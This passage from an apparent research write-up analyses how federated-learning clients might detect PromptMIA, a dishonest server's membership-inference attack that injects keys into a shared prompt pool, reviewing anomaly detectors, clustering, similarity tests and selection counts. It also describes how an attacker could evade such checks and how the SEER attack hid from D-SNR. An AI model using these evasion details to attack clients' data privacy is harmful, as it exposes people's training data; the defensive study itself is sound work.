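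If LOF ran with 19 neighbours and the Elliptic Envelope was fitted to all 20 keys, their failure to flag PromptMIA's keys is not evidence that spreading the keys out conceals them. With these settings, LOF cannot flag even four identical keys, and the Elliptic Envelope would flag honest keys first.

### Why the other two detectors flag honest keys

One-Class SVM comes close to the same kind of tie. By default, γ is 1/(dv), where d is the number of dimensions and v is the variance of all the entries in the keys. The squared distance between two typical keys is about 2dv, so their kernel value is about e⁻², or 0.14. If every pair had exactly this value, training would give each key the same weight of 1/20, and all keys would lie on the boundary, where f(x) = 0. In a real pool, small differences in distance decide which keys end up just outside, and the training procedure's numerical tolerance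 may decide some cases too.

The detector also trains on the keys it tests, so injected keys affect where the boundary goes, and four of them make up a fifth of the training data. scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection* warns that One-Class SVM is sensitive to outliers and therefore doesn't perform very well at finding them. The method is better suited to learning a boundary from clean data and testing new points against it, which a client could do only if it already had trusted keys.

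Isolation Forest can still rank keys in a small pool, but its default threshold of 0.5 is badly placed for one. A score of 0.5 corresponds to the average number of cuts needed to isolate a point when points are evenly scattered. In a large data set with a dense middle, most points need more cuts than this and score below the threshold. Twenty keys spread over 768 dimensions have no dense middle, so honest keys should score close to 0.5, and some will land above it. With 100 trees, the random choice of cuts alone shifts a key's score by about 0.01, enough to move a borderline key across the threshold. Each tree can make at most 19 cuts, so it uses at most 19 of the 768 coordinates.

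The perfect recall is harder to explain. An attack designed to blend in should not have all four keys detected in every pool, so the injected keys probably differed from honest keys in some detectable way, possibly in their length. Adversarial keys have the same length as the target query, but honest keys can be shorter than the queries they attract. If queries are longer than honest keys, the injected keys have more extreme coordinates and random cuts isolate them early. Rerunning the detector on keys scaled to the same length would test this explanation. If recall fell sharply, a server could evade Isolation Forest just by shortening its keys.

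### Settings that the paper does not report

Nguyen and colleagues note that the four detectors are available in scikit-learn and describe how each works, but do not give the settings they used. They refer to the test as "naively applying anomaly detection", which suggests the defaults. These would have the following consequences for a pool of 20 keys:

| Detector | Documented default | Consequence for 20 keys |
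|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 100 trees, up to 256 points per tree, threshold 0.5 | Every tree uses all 20 keys; a key with slightly fewer cuts than average gets flagged |
| Local Outlier Factor | 20 neighbours, Euclidean distance, threshold 1.5 | At most 19 neighbours; no score above about 1.05 |
| One-Class SVM | ν = 0.5 | Training may leave up to 10 keys outside the boundary |
| Elliptic Envelope | Contamination of 0.1 | The detector flags about two keys in every pool, including clean ones |

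Contamination is the share of the data that the user expects to be outliers. Isolation Forest and LOF also accept this setting. When it is set, they flag that share of the keys instead of using a fixed threshold.

The reported results allow a partial check of the detector settings. A precision of 0.267 at full recall means that Isolation Forest flagged 15 keys per pair of pools, or 7.5 per pool. On the four-set mixture, the number varied from 5.3 with DeiT to 10.3 with ViT. A fixed contamination setting would have produced roughly the same number each time, so the default threshold of 0.5 is the better explanation. One-Class SVM flagged about 4.9 keys per pool, which is within the limit of 10 set by the default ν.

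Elliptic Envelope is the exception, since its results on the four-set mixture imply between 3.5 and 4.6 flags per pool, about twice what the default contamination would give. A contamination of 0.2, the true share of injected keys in an attacked pool, would produce four flags. The estimate is rough because it depends on very few correct flags, but this detector may have flagged the right number of keys and still chosen the wrong ones.

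LOF's zeros have two possible explanations. With the default settings, it would have flagged nothing, so its precision would be undefined and reported as 0 only by convention. With a fixed contamination, it would have flagged some keys in every pool, all of them honest. Neither outcome stops the attack, but the second is worse for a client because flagging honest keys also damages the pool.

### Detectors and settings that remain untested

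The experiment shows that common detectors fail when a client applies them to raw keys without adapting them to a small pool. It does not establish whether injected keys are hard to detect in general, and for Isolation Forest that may depend only on the threshold. Precision and recall measure performance at one threshold, while scikit-learn's comparison of LOF and Isolation Forest uses the area under the ROC curve, which covers all thresholds. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal point, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

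In the published results, every injected key scored above the threshold and about 70% of honest keys scored below it, so the area under the curve must be at least about 0.70 and could be as high as 1. If the injected keys all scored higher than the honest ones, a higher threshold would remove all false flags without missing any attacks. If the honest keys that crossed the threshold usually scored higher than the injected ones, no threshold would work well. The raw scores from the existing experiment would be enough to tell which case holds.

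A client could also scale all keys to length one before running the detectors, so that the keys differ only in direction. LOF's default distance is Euclidean, which depends on both direction and length. After scaling, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2cos(k, k′), so Euclidean distance ranks pairs of keys exactly as cosine similarity does. LOF would then compare keys by the same measure as the selection rule, although scaling might also remove the trace that Isolation Forest seems to have found.

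Reducing the number of dimensions would address the ties in Elliptic Envelope. Twenty keys satisfy the rule in the scikit-learn documentation only in four dimensions or fewer, since 4² is 16 and 5² is 25. The client could get four dimensions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, but this would help only if the injected keys stood out in those dimensions. Honest keys that serve very different kinds of input could account for most of the variation, and the client would then discard the dimensions that separate injected keys from honest ones.

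PromptMIA's method of making keys may leave a simpler trace. In Nguyen and colleagues' pseudocode, each adversarial key combines the target query with a random sideways vector whose coordinates initially all lie between 0 and 1. Because the coordinates are all positive, two such vectors point in broadly similar directions, typically with a cosine similarity of 0.75. If the target query is almost perpendicular to their common direction, two injected keys that each have a similarity of s to the query have a similarity of about 0.75 + 0.25s² to each other, which is 0.86 for s = 0.65. If the sideways vectors were drawn evenly from all directions, the similarity would be only 0.42.

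If the experiments followed this pseudocode, the four injected keys formed a fairly tight group, and their coordinates would have a clearly positive average. A client could look for such a group by comparing every pair of keys in the pool, without knowing which sample the server was targeting. None of the four detectors checks either property directly, and LOF is designed to flag sparse points rather than dense groups. An attacker can easily avoid both traces by drawing the coordinates from a normal distribution centred on zero, which makes the sideways vectors almost perpendicular to one another.

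Learned detectors also remain untested. Nguyen and colleagues leave neural-network methods such as autoencoders to future work and doubt that they would be effective with so few prompts in a pool. That doubt applies to a network trained on a single pool. Since the attack procedure is public, a defender could train a classifier on thousands of simulated honest and attacked pools, though it might detect only the attacks it was trained on. *SABRE-FL* filters client updates at the server using the shift that a backdoor trigger causes in the features of poisoned images. This method would not reveal PromptMIA, because a dishonest server that overwrites keys leaves the images unchanged.

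A server would also adapt to a stronger detector, for example by using PromptMIA's optional tilt towards honest keys. A useful test would therefore vary the tilt and measure how many injected keys the detector finds and how often the server still guesses correctly. A detector that missed some tilted keys could still be worthwhile if evading it required so much tilt that the server's guesses became unreliable.

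## Clustering and spherical distributions as models of honest keys

The four scikit-learn detectors use general definitions of an outlier that don't account for how keys arise. Honest keys move towards groups of similar queries during training, so a defender could model those groups and look for keys that don't fit them. Clustering methods find the groups, and probability distributions describe how spread out each group is.

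### K-means and spherical k-means

K-means divides points into K clusters, where the user chooses K. It starts with K centres, often chosen from the points themselves. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. This reduces the sum of the squared distances between points and their centres, but the result can depend on the starting centres.

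Spherical k-means clusters keys by direction. It scales every key to length one and assigns it to the centre with the highest cosine similarity. It then recomputes each centre as the sum of its cluster's keys, scaled to length one. This suits a prompt pool because selection ignores length, whereas ordinary k-means can put two keys that differ only in length into different clusters.

Neither method flags outliers by itself, since every key must belong to some cluster. The defender has to add a rule, such as flagging keys far from their centre, very small clusters, or unusually tight ones. An invented pool of 11 keys in a plane shows how much the choice matters. All the keys have length one, so an angle is enough to describe each of them:

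| Keys | Angles |
|---|---|
| Honest, common images | 0°, 12°, 24°, 36° |
| Honest, other common images | 120°, 132°, 144° |
| Honest, rare disease | 230° |
| Injected | 78°, 79°, 80° |

With K = 4, spherical k-means finds exactly these groups. The keys farthest from their centre are those at 0° and 36°, so a rule that flags distant keys flags two honest ones. A rule that flags tiny clusters flags the rare-disease key. Only a rule that flags tight clusters finds the injected keys, and it has to ignore single-key clusters, because a single key always coincides with its own centre.

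With K = 3, the method merges the injected keys with the honest keys that lie between 120° and 144°. The merged cluster is wide, which hides the tight group of injected keys, and its centre is at about 105°. The key farthest from that centre is the honest one at 144°. A defender who doesn't know the right K cannot tell which of these results to trust.

### DBSCAN and HDBSCAN

DBSCAN is a density method that takes a radius ε and a minimum count m instead of K. A key with at least m keys within ε, counting itself, is a core key. Core keys within ε of each other share a cluster. A non-core key within ε of a core key joins that key's cluster, and the remaining keys are noise. With ε = 15° and m = 3, DBSCAN finds three clusters in the invented pool and marks only the rare-disease key as noise. The injected keys form one of the three clusters, so they are not flagged.

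HDBSCAN replaces the single radius with a whole range. It measures each key's core distance, the radius at which the key would become a core key, and defines the distance between keys a and b as

max(core(a), core(b), d(a, b))

This pushes isolated keys further away. HDBSCAN then links all the keys by the shortest possible tree and cuts the links in order from longest to shortest. Groups below a minimum size count as noise, and the method keeps the clusters that survive the widest range of cuts. Each cluster gets a stability score:

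stability = Σ over members of (1/distance at which the member leaves − 1/distance at which the cluster appears)

In the example, with m and the minimum cluster size both set to 3, the injected group scores about 1.4 and the larger honest group scores 0.07. The injected keys are therefore by far the clearest cluster in the pool under HDBSCAN. FLAME, a server-side defence, applies HDBSCAN to client updates rather than keys.

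In 768 dimensions, some DBSCAN settings can mark the honest keys as outliers and keep the injected ones. Random keys of length one are between 1.33 and 1.49 apart. Four injected keys that each have a similarity of 0.6 to the target, and differ from it in independent directions, are only about 1.13 apart. If the honest keys were as scattered as random ones, DBSCAN with ε = 1.2 and m = 4 would put the four injected keys in the only cluster and mark all 16 honest keys as noise. A client that discarded the noise would keep only the attacker's keys. With m = 5, it would mark all 20 keys as noise.

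### How PFPT merges prompts

PFPT, the method of Weng and colleagues, uses clustering to merge clients' prompts, not to catch attackers. It is non-parametric, so the data determine the number of clusters. The method assumes that the server holds summary prompts φ₁, …, φₙ and that each client uses φᵢ with probability pᵢ. A client that uses φᵢ has its own version of it, drawn from a Gaussian centred on φᵢ. This Gaussian isn't spherical, because a neural network sets a separate variance for each coordinate.

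The server sees only the prompts that clients upload, and works backwards from them:

1. It allows for as many summary prompts as the clients have uploaded in total.
2. For one client at a time, it matches the uploaded prompts to summary prompts. Matching an upload ω to φᵢ scores log N(ω; φᵢ, Σᵢ) + log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)), where N is the Gaussian density and Σᵢ contains the variances. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for one-to-one matching, finds the matches with the highest total score.
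3. It adjusts the summary prompts, variances and probabilities to fit the matches, and alternates between this step and the previous one.
4. It deletes every summary prompt that has no match.

Each upload must match exactly one summary prompt, and a summary prompt can take at most one upload from each client.

The method clusters prompts, but the same calculation shows how it would cluster keys. Suppose one of ten clients uploads an injected key at right angles to every honest key, all keys have length one, and the standard deviation is 0.05 in every coordinate. Matching the injected key to an honest summary, rather than to one at its own position, lowers the log density by 2 / (2 × 0.05²) = 400. The other term gives popular summaries a higher score, but a summary that nine in ten clients use scores only 4.4 more than one that a single client uses, so the injected key keeps its own cluster.

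This could help a dishonest client, because PFPT would pass on an outlying key at full strength, whereas plain averaging leaves a tenth of the client's change in the global pool. But an injected key close to an honest one would merge with it and lose most of its effect. The rule of one upload per client also prevents the server from merging four copies sent by the same client, whereas an ordinary Gaussian mixture could merge them.

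The deletion step works against the attacker, but it doesn't distinguish between attacks and rare data. Clients upload only the prompts they have selected and trained. If no participant in the next round selects the injected key, nothing matches it and the server deletes it. The server also deletes an honest key for a rare disease in any round when the hospital that treats the disease doesn't participate.

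None of this restrains a dishonest server, which can aggregate the uploads with PFPT and overwrite keys afterwards.

Another experiment by Weng and colleagues shows that much of PFPT's advantage on mixed image sets came from prompt selection, not from clustering. They gave the competing methods the L2P selection step and repeated the comparison:

| Test accuracy (%) | Plain averaging | Plain averaging with selection | PFPT |
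|---|---|---|---|
| Four sets, α = 0.5 | 59.5 | 75.9 | 76.9 |
| Four sets, α = 0.1 | 48.7 | 66.2 | 70.3 |
| Four sets, imbalanced | 39.3 | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| TinyImageNet, α = 0.1 | 78.6 | 77.8 | 82.3 |

On the four-set mixture, selection alone closed most of the gap, probably because inputs from different visual domains selected different prompts and averaging therefore mixed them less. This gives some support to the idea that honest keys settle near distinct groups of queries, at least when the groups differ as much as handwritten digits and photographs of faces.

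### Two meanings of "spherical"

A spherical Gaussian is a cloud with the same variance σ² in every direction. In d dimensions, its density around a key k is

p(q) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖q − k‖² / (2σ²))

The cloud is round, but its points can have any length. The von Mises-Fisher distribution describes directions only, so all its points lie on the surface of a sphere of radius one. Its density is

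f(x) = C(κ) · exp(κ μᵀx), where C(κ) = κ^(d/2 − 1) / ((2π)^(d/2) · I_(d/2 − 1)(κ))

Here μ is the central direction and μᵀx is the cosine similarity between x and μ. The concentration κ determines how tightly the points gather around μ, and at κ = 0 they are spread evenly over the sphere. I is the modified Bessel function, which appears only in the constant that makes the total probability 1. Restricting a spherical Gaussian centered on a key of length one to points of length one gives a von Mises-Fisher distribution with κ = 1/σ².

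In 768 dimensions, small errors in each coordinate add up. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.05 per coordinate has a typical length of 0.05 × √768, or about 1.39, while the key has length one. The noise is almost perpendicular to the key, so a typical query (key plus noise) has a length of about 1.71 and a cosine similarity of 0.59 to the key. A query of length one at the same distance from the key would have a similarity of only 0.04, about as low as for an unrelated vector. A defender therefore has to decide whether to scale queries to length one before interpreting a value of σ.

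### Estimating the spread from queries

Banerjee and colleagues (2005), in *Clustering on the Unit Hypersphere using von Mises-Fisher Distributions*, give the standard estimate of concentration. For n directions x₁, …, xₙ, it uses the length of their average:

r = ‖x₁ + … + xₙ‖ / n

κ ≈ r(d − r²) / (1 − r²)

The value of r is 1 when all the directions agree and 0 when they cancel out. In 768 dimensions, r = 0.6 corresponds to a concentration of about 720, so concentrations in the hundreds are not unusual.

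The estimate has to be computed from queries, because each cluster in this model has only one key. For a single key, r is 1 and the formula divides by zero. Pooling a few keys gives a misleading estimate. Four keys at right angles to one another share no common direction, yet their average has a length of 0.5, which gives an estimate of about 512.

A client can compute queries for its own data, but the server cannot. With 625 images and 20 keys, a client has an average of 31 queries per key. If the true r is 0.6, a sample of 31 typically estimates the concentration at about 765 instead of 720, which is accurate enough for many purposes. Non-IID data will leave some keys with far fewer queries, and a key used only for other clients' data may have none.

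### The false-positive bound of Nguyen and colleagues

Nguyen and colleagues use spherical Gaussians to argue that PromptMIA rarely produces false positives. They assume that each honest key kᵢ is the centre of a group of queries, that every query unrelated to the target belongs to the group of its closest honest key, and that the queries in group i follow a spherical Gaussian with mean kᵢ and variance σᵢ².

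Take a client that holds a single input, which is not the target. The server wrongly concludes that the target is present only if the input selects all four injected keys. Each injected key a must then be more similar to the query than each honest key b. For keys of equal length, this means

(a − b) · q > 0

Under the Gaussian assumption, the left-hand side follows an ordinary one-dimensional normal distribution. Its mean is (a − b) · kᵢ and its standard deviation is σᵢ‖a − b‖. The probability that it is positive is Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and

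z = (a − b) · kᵢ / (σᵢ‖a − b‖)

Four injected and 16 honest keys give 64 such comparisons. All of them must go the attacker's way, so their joint probability cannot exceed that of the least likely one. The input could belong to any group, so the bound takes the worst group:

false-positive rate ≤ max over i of [min over a and b of Φ(z)]

Since PromptMIA never misses a target that is present, its advantage is at least 1 minus this bound. The attack should therefore work best when the honest groups are compact and the target lies far from them.

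For example, suppose all keys have length one, σ is 0.05, and each honest key has a similarity of 0.2 to at least one injected key. Comparing that injected key with the honest key at the centre of the group gives (a − b) · kᵢ = 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and ‖a − b‖ = √1.6 = 1.26. Then z = −12.6, and the bound is about 6 × 10⁻³⁷.

The probability is this small because the distribution is spherical. The noise has a total length of 1.39, but it is spread evenly over 768 directions, and only the part along a − b can move the query from the honest key to the injected one. If the queries instead varied in just 21 directions, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each, the noise would have almost the same total length. But if a − b were one of those directions, z would be −2.1 and the bound would be 1.8%. The result depends on how much queries vary along the line between an honest key and an injected one, which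 Nguyen and colleagues do not report.

### How well the premises hold

L2P's training rule resembles k-means, except that each query pulls all four of the keys it selects, whereas a point in k-means pulls only one centre. Two keys that the same queries always select together receive the same pull and end up pointing in the same direction. If the data formed five well-separated groups of queries, a pool of 20 honest keys could settle into five tight clusters, each made up of four keys that are all centres of the same group.

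Other honest keys, such as unused keys and the rare-disease key that stops about halfway to its queries, are not centres. Unused keys do not directly weaken the bound, because no queries belong to them. But they leave the remaining keys to cover all the queries, which makes the groups wider and the bound weaker.

The evidence for the Gaussian shape is visual. Nguyen and colleagues took a ViT-B/32 model trained on CIFAR-10 for 60 rounds, grouped the queries around the keys with k-means, and drew each group as a round cloud in a t-SNE plot. t-SNE shows high-dimensional data in two dimensions by turning the distances around each point into probabilities of being neighbours, then searching for a layout with similar probabilities. It adjusts the distance scale at each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. This evens out dense and sparse regions, so the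 size of a cluster in the plot is a poor guide to its real spread.

A round patch in a t-SNE plot therefore cannot show that a group varies equally in 768 directions. A direct check would compute the covariance of the queries in each group and measure the share of variance in the widest direction. For a spherical Gaussian, that share is 1/768, or 0.13%, apart from sampling error. Image features rarely come close to this, because a few properties, such as the object's class or the background, usually account for much of the variation.

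The test of the premises on non-IID data has the same weakness. Nguyen and colleagues plotted clusters from PFPT on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1 and α = 0.5, and judged that both resembled mixtures of Gaussians. They also cite the attack's high success rate at α = 0.1, which shows that the attack works on uneven data, but it could do so without Gaussian clusters. CIFAR-10 is also an easy case, with only ten classes for 20 keys. In PFPT's own t-SNE plots for CIFAR-100, the prompts spread out more as the clients' data became more uneven. If keys and queries spread out in the same way, a threshold set on a balanced federation would flag too many honest keys on an uneven one.

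The bound also applies to one input at a time, but the server evaluates a whole batch, in which four inputs can each select one injected key. The injected key does not have to rank above all 16 honest keys for any of these inputs, because a key in fourth place is also selected. Multiplying the single-input bound by the number of inputs does not cover these cases.

Nguyen and colleagues do prove a bound for batches, but for an attack in which each input selects one key and the server injects one:

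false-positive rate ≤ Σ over i of bᵢ · Φ(−Dᵢ / (2σᵢ))

bᵢ is the number of inputs from group i, and Dᵢ is the smallest distance between honest key i and any position where the server might put the injected key. Adding up the inputs is valid here because a single input is enough to cause the error. The paper's main experiments use four keys.

The measured success rates better indicate how often unrelated inputs select injected keys. On the four-set mixture, with 1,024 inputs per batch, the success rate is close to 80%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 40% because the attack never misses. If inputs select the four injected keys independently, about one input in 650 must include each injected key among its four choices. If the same inputs always select all four injected keys, the figure is one in 2,000. By comparison, one input in five would select a key chosen at random.

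Unrelated inputs therefore avoid the injected keys, as Nguyen and colleagues argue, but the Gaussian model greatly exaggerates how strongly they do so. With σ = 0.05 in the numerical case above, the kind of false accusations the bound describes would practically never happen at any batch size.

### A mutual-similarity test

A client can turn the comparison of every pair of keys into a precise test that needs no queries. The following version is a derivation from PromptMIA's construction, and Nguyen and colleagues did not run it. Scaled to length one, each injected key has the form

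k = s · q + √(1 − s²) · o

where q is the direction of the target query, s is the chosen similarity to it, and o is a random direction perpendicular to q. For two injected keys with the same s, the cosine similarity is

cos(k, k′) = s² + (1 − s²) · (o · o′)

If the random parts are independent in direction, o · o′ is close to 0, so keys with s = 0.6 have a mutual similarity of about 0.36. The February 2026 pseudocode uses all-positive coordinates, for which o · o′ can be about 0.75, and this raises the mutual similarity to 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.75 = 0.84.

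A careful attacker could also choose random parts that point away from each other. Four directions cannot all be strongly opposed, however. The lowest similarity that every pair among them can have is −1/3, which sets a minimum for the injected keys:

| Similarity to target (s) | Independent directions | Positive coordinates | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
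| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The minimum rises with s, and s must exceed the similarity between the target and its closest honest key. Once training has brought honest keys close to the queries, the group is much harder for an attacker to hide.

To run the test, a client computes the similarity of all 190 pairs in a pool of 20 keys. It then finds the set of four keys whose least similar pair is as similar as possible, and flags all four if that pair's similarity exceeds a threshold. There are only 4,845 sets of four keys, so the search takes almost no time.

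The threshold depends on how similar honest keys are to one another, which the published experiments do not report. If honest keys were as scattered as random directions, their similarities would mostly stay within 0.1 of zero, and even the independent version at s = 0.6 would stand out. But honest keys that the same inputs select together may have similarities above 0.84, and they would tend to form groups of four because each input selects four keys. Starting values could also cause false flags, since unused honest keys would have a mutual similarity of about 0.75 if the program drew their coordinates from positive numbers.

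To set a threshold, a defender would need the value of the best set of four in many pools without injected keys. These measurements should cover different training rounds, frozen models and levels of uneven data, as well as pools with unused keys. The defender would also need the typical similarity between a query and its closest honest key, since this determines s. Anyone who trains an honest federation can record both.

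### Angles and cosines in defences against malicious clients

Several recent defences use cosines and angles to judge the direction of client updates rather than keys. In *GShield* (2025), the server clusters updates by cosine similarity during an initial trusted phase and fits a Gaussian to honest behaviour. It then compares the similarity scores of later updates with that distribution. Modelling scores avoids fitting a distribution to every coordinate of a large update. A client could do the same with similarities between keys, but it would need some early rounds in which it trusted the server.

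*ASMR* (2025) needs no trusted phase. It scales all updates to length one and measures the angle between each update and all the others. Small angles count as support from other clients, and the server excludes updates with too little support. The boundary for exclusion adapts to each round, so the method does not require the number of malicious clients as an input.

Other work treats close agreement as a warning sign. In *STAR-FL* (2026), the server reduces the updates to the model's last layer with principal component analysis and divides them into clusters. Malicious clients that train the same backdoor send similar updates, so their cluster has a higher average cosine similarity than the honest one. The method doesn't reject the smaller cluster by default, because it may be the honest one. *Defending the Edge* (2025) checks for both poor alignment and close agreement. It scores how well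 each client's parameters align with the global model, and treats poor alignment as a sign of a backdoor. It also records each client's highest similarity to any other client, because high similarity within a subgroup suggests collusion.

These rules would disagree about four injected keys with a mutual similarity of 0.84 among scattered honest keys. *ASMR*'s rule would count the injected keys' similarity in their favor and make the honest keys look isolated, while *STAR-FL*'s rule would treat the injected keys as the suspicious group. *STAR-FL*'s rule fits a prompt pool better because honest keys are supposed to serve different inputs, whereas honest clients train the same model and have some reason to agree. But it would also flag honest keys that became similar during training.

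## Detection by clients when the server is dishonest

The scikit-learn detectors and the mutual-similarity test use only the pool that a client has just received, but the client can also draw on other information. It can compute queries for its own images and count how often they select each key. It can keep the pool from every round in which it took part, which takes little storage because a pool of 20 keys with 768 numbers each fills about 60 kilobytes. If the federation lets clients communicate with one another, a client can also compare its pool with theirs. It can't see other clients' data, and it doesn't know which image, if any, the server is looking for.

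### Discarding keys that match a query too well

A client that removes keys almost identical to one of its queries defeats the crude version of PromptMIA, in which all four injected keys copy the target query. No threshold works well against the real version. If the similarity between the target and its closest honest key is 0.60, as in the earlier made-up example, the injected keys have similarities of 0.62 to 0.67, so a threshold of 0.95 never removes them. A threshold of 0.60 would remove them, but training pulls honest keys towards queries, and many images probably match an honest key at least that well, so the client would also discard the honest keys that serve its data best.

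### Comparing the pool with an earlier one

Overwriting a key makes it jump, whereas training moves it gradually. The training settings limit how far training can move a key. Nguyen and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that seldom changes any coordinate by much more than the learning rate in one step, and their learning rate is 0.0001. One step moves a key of 768 coordinates by at most about 0.0001 × √768, or 0.0028. A client that goes through 625 images once in batches of 32 takes 20 steps, so the limit is about 0.055 per round. Averaging doesn't raise the limit, because the mean of several moves is never longer than the longest of them.

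With 10 of 80 clients in each round, a client takes part about every eighth round. Over eight rounds, honest training can move a key by up to 0.44, which turns a key of length one by at most 26 degrees. Replacing that key with a perpendicular one of the same length is a move of 1.41. PromptMIA also doesn't change the attached prompt, while honest training updates a key and its prompt together, so a large change in a key is more suspicious if its prompt has hardly changed.

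These figures are derived, not tested, and they depend on the amount of local training. Five passes over the data per round would raise the eight-round limit to 2.2, enough for an honest key to reverse direction. About a third of the gaps between a client's rounds are longer than eight rounds. A client also has no earlier copy in its first round, and first rounds make up about 13% of participation over 60 rounds.

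The aggregation method also affects what a client can infer from changes in the keys. PFPT creates, merges and deletes prompts, so a key without a predecessor can be legitimate. A dishonest server could also spread its changes over several rounds to keep each one small.

### Comparing pools between clients

Some attacks depend on the server sending different models to different clients. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, used this to defeat secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' uploads. In their simplest attack, the server sends the target client the honest model and sends everyone else a model that produces no update. The sum then equals the target client's update.

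Their stealthier attack also performs membership inference. In a ResNet-20 image classifier, the server alters the target client's model so that two parameters receive an update only if a chosen image is in the batch. The server switches off the same two parameters for all other clients. The attack detected every image that was present. Its accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and stayed above 96% in the worst configuration.

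The other clients can notice the simpler attack because their updates are zero throughout. Pasquini and colleagues point out that the target client cannot notice it without contacting the others. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) therefore recommends checking that all clients received the same model. For a prompt pool, clients could do this by exchanging a short digital fingerprint of the pool.

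PromptMIA would pass this check because its server sends the same altered pool to every participating client. The comparison still stops the server from singling out one client. Contact between clients also makes old copies of the pool more useful. At least one of the ten clients in a round has also taken part in the previous round with 76% probability, and that client can use its one-round-old copy to warn the others if a key has changed abruptly.

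Clients in a standard federation communicate only with the server. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *United We Defend*, argue that groups of cooperating clients are realistic when one person owns several devices or when several institutions share an administration. Their defence uses such a group to make membership inference harder, not to detect a dishonest server. To cooperate, phones that belong to strangers would need a channel the server doesn't control.

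### Counting how often images select each key

PromptMIA needs keys that the target image selects and most other images do not. This suggests that a client could check how many of its images select each key. The reasoning below is untested.

In the CIFAR experiments, an average client has 625 images, and each image selects four keys. That makes 2,500 selections, or an average of 125 per key in a pool of 20. The target adds only one selection to each of the four injected keys. Before training, a client could therefore count the images that select each key and flag every key with a count between one and, say, nine. It can ignore keys with a count of zero because it won't change them. The check adds almost no computation, since the client has to compute the queries anyway.

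The server can't easily raise these counts without ruining its own attack. Suppose that each injected key attracts λ images on average from a client that does not hold the target. If images select the injected keys independently, the number of images per key roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. The server wrongly concludes that the target is present if every injected key attracts at least one image. Its advantage is therefore

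advantage = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ))⁴

| Other images per injected key (λ) | Average count if the target is present | Server's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 1 | 2 | 84% |
| 2 | 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 11 | 0.02% |

The attack is already useless by the time an injected key is selected a tenth as often as the average honest key. At λ = 4, where the server has almost no advantage left, a client that flags keys selected fewer than ten times would still catch 98% of the injected keys. If the same images tend to select several injected keys at once, the server's false positives rise, and it must keep λ even lower.

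The published success rates suggest similarly low counts. On the mixture of four image sets, the earlier estimate was that one image in 650 to 2,000 selects a given injected key. The average client there holds 1,500 images, so between 0.8 and 2.3 images besides the target would select each injected key, compared with 300 for an average key.

The argument assumes the published decision rule, in which the server checks only whether all four prompts have changed. A server that could learn more from the size or direction of the changes might tolerate higher counts. The server also needs only one of the four keys to stay rare, so a client should check each key separately rather than wait for all four counts to be low.

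#### Rare honest data

Low counts are also common in honest federations. When a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5 divides ten classes among clients, a client with 625 images has, on average, about one class with only one to five images. If those images have their own key, its count is as low as an injected key's.

Often such images will select one specialised key and three that many other images use, which would distinguish them from the target of an attack with four rare keys. But L2P's training can also move four honest keys close to the same group of queries. A client with only one image from that group would see four keys with a count of one each, the same pattern that PromptMIA produces.

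A client can separate some of these cases by comparing the current pool with an earlier one. If a key matched three of the client's images eight rounds ago and matches three now, the client probably has some unusual data. A fall from 120 images to one suggests that someone has replaced the key. This comparison fails if the server overwrites a key that the client never used.

Counts from other clients would also help, because an honest key that is rare for one client should be common for another. But sharing counts reveals something about each client's data, and the hospital that uses a rare-disease key takes part in only one round in eight, so its counts would be missing from most rounds.

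#### Look-alike images

Images that resemble the target cause the opposite error. Suppose a clinic's data include 40 nearly identical slices from the target patient's scan. All 40 may select the four injected keys, which would then pass a threshold of ten images, and the server would correctly learn that the patient is in the data. Counting patients instead of images would reduce the count to one, provided the client knows which images come from the same patient.

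Pasquini and colleagues found that most errors in their attack came from look-alikes, images with features similar to the target's. They note that the server still learns from such an error that the client has something like the target. A key that attracts a few look-alikes therefore still gives the server useful information, though with less certainty.

#### Responding without revealing the target

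If the count check flags keys mainly when the target is present, a client that refuses to upload after a flag reveals to the server that it probably has the target. It is safer for the client to exclude the flagged keys, match the affected images to their next-best keys, and return the flagged keys and prompts unchanged. The upload then looks like one from a client without the target. Checks that use only the pool avoid this problem because their results don't depend on the client's data.

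### Malicious servers in other federated attacks

Most research on client-side detection concerns gradient inversion, in which the server reconstructs training images from clients' updates. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) showed that clients could detect the earlier malicious-server attacks of this type. Some of these attacks need conspicuous weights, such as image filters with a single non-zero entry. Others suppress the gradients of all images but one, so the batch average exposes that image.

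To detect the suppression, Garov and colleagues introduced the disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio (D-SNR). For each layer, the client measures the length of every image's gradient and computes

D-SNR = largest length / (sum of all lengths − largest length)

The final score is the highest value across all layers. If four images have gradients of lengths 9, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. In the experiments, these attacks succeeded only when the score was unusually high, and weakening the manipulation enough to produce a normal score made them fail.

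D-SNR resembles the selection count, since both are meant to find parameters that a single image controls. Applied to a key, the ratio would be infinite whenever exactly one image in the batch selected it. In a batch of eight, this would happen to about a third of honest keys if images used all 20 keys evenly, so it is better to count selections over all of a client's data. Garov and colleagues also defend flagging an honest model with a high score, because that model does expose one image. The same holds for an honest key that only one of a client's images selects, since the server can learn something about that image from the key's change even if nobody planned an attack.

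They then built an attack, SEER, that avoids both kinds of trace. The server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder, which separates one image from the rest in a space that clients cannot see. SEER recovered images from batches as large as 512 while its D-SNR stayed in the normal range.

#### Later detectors

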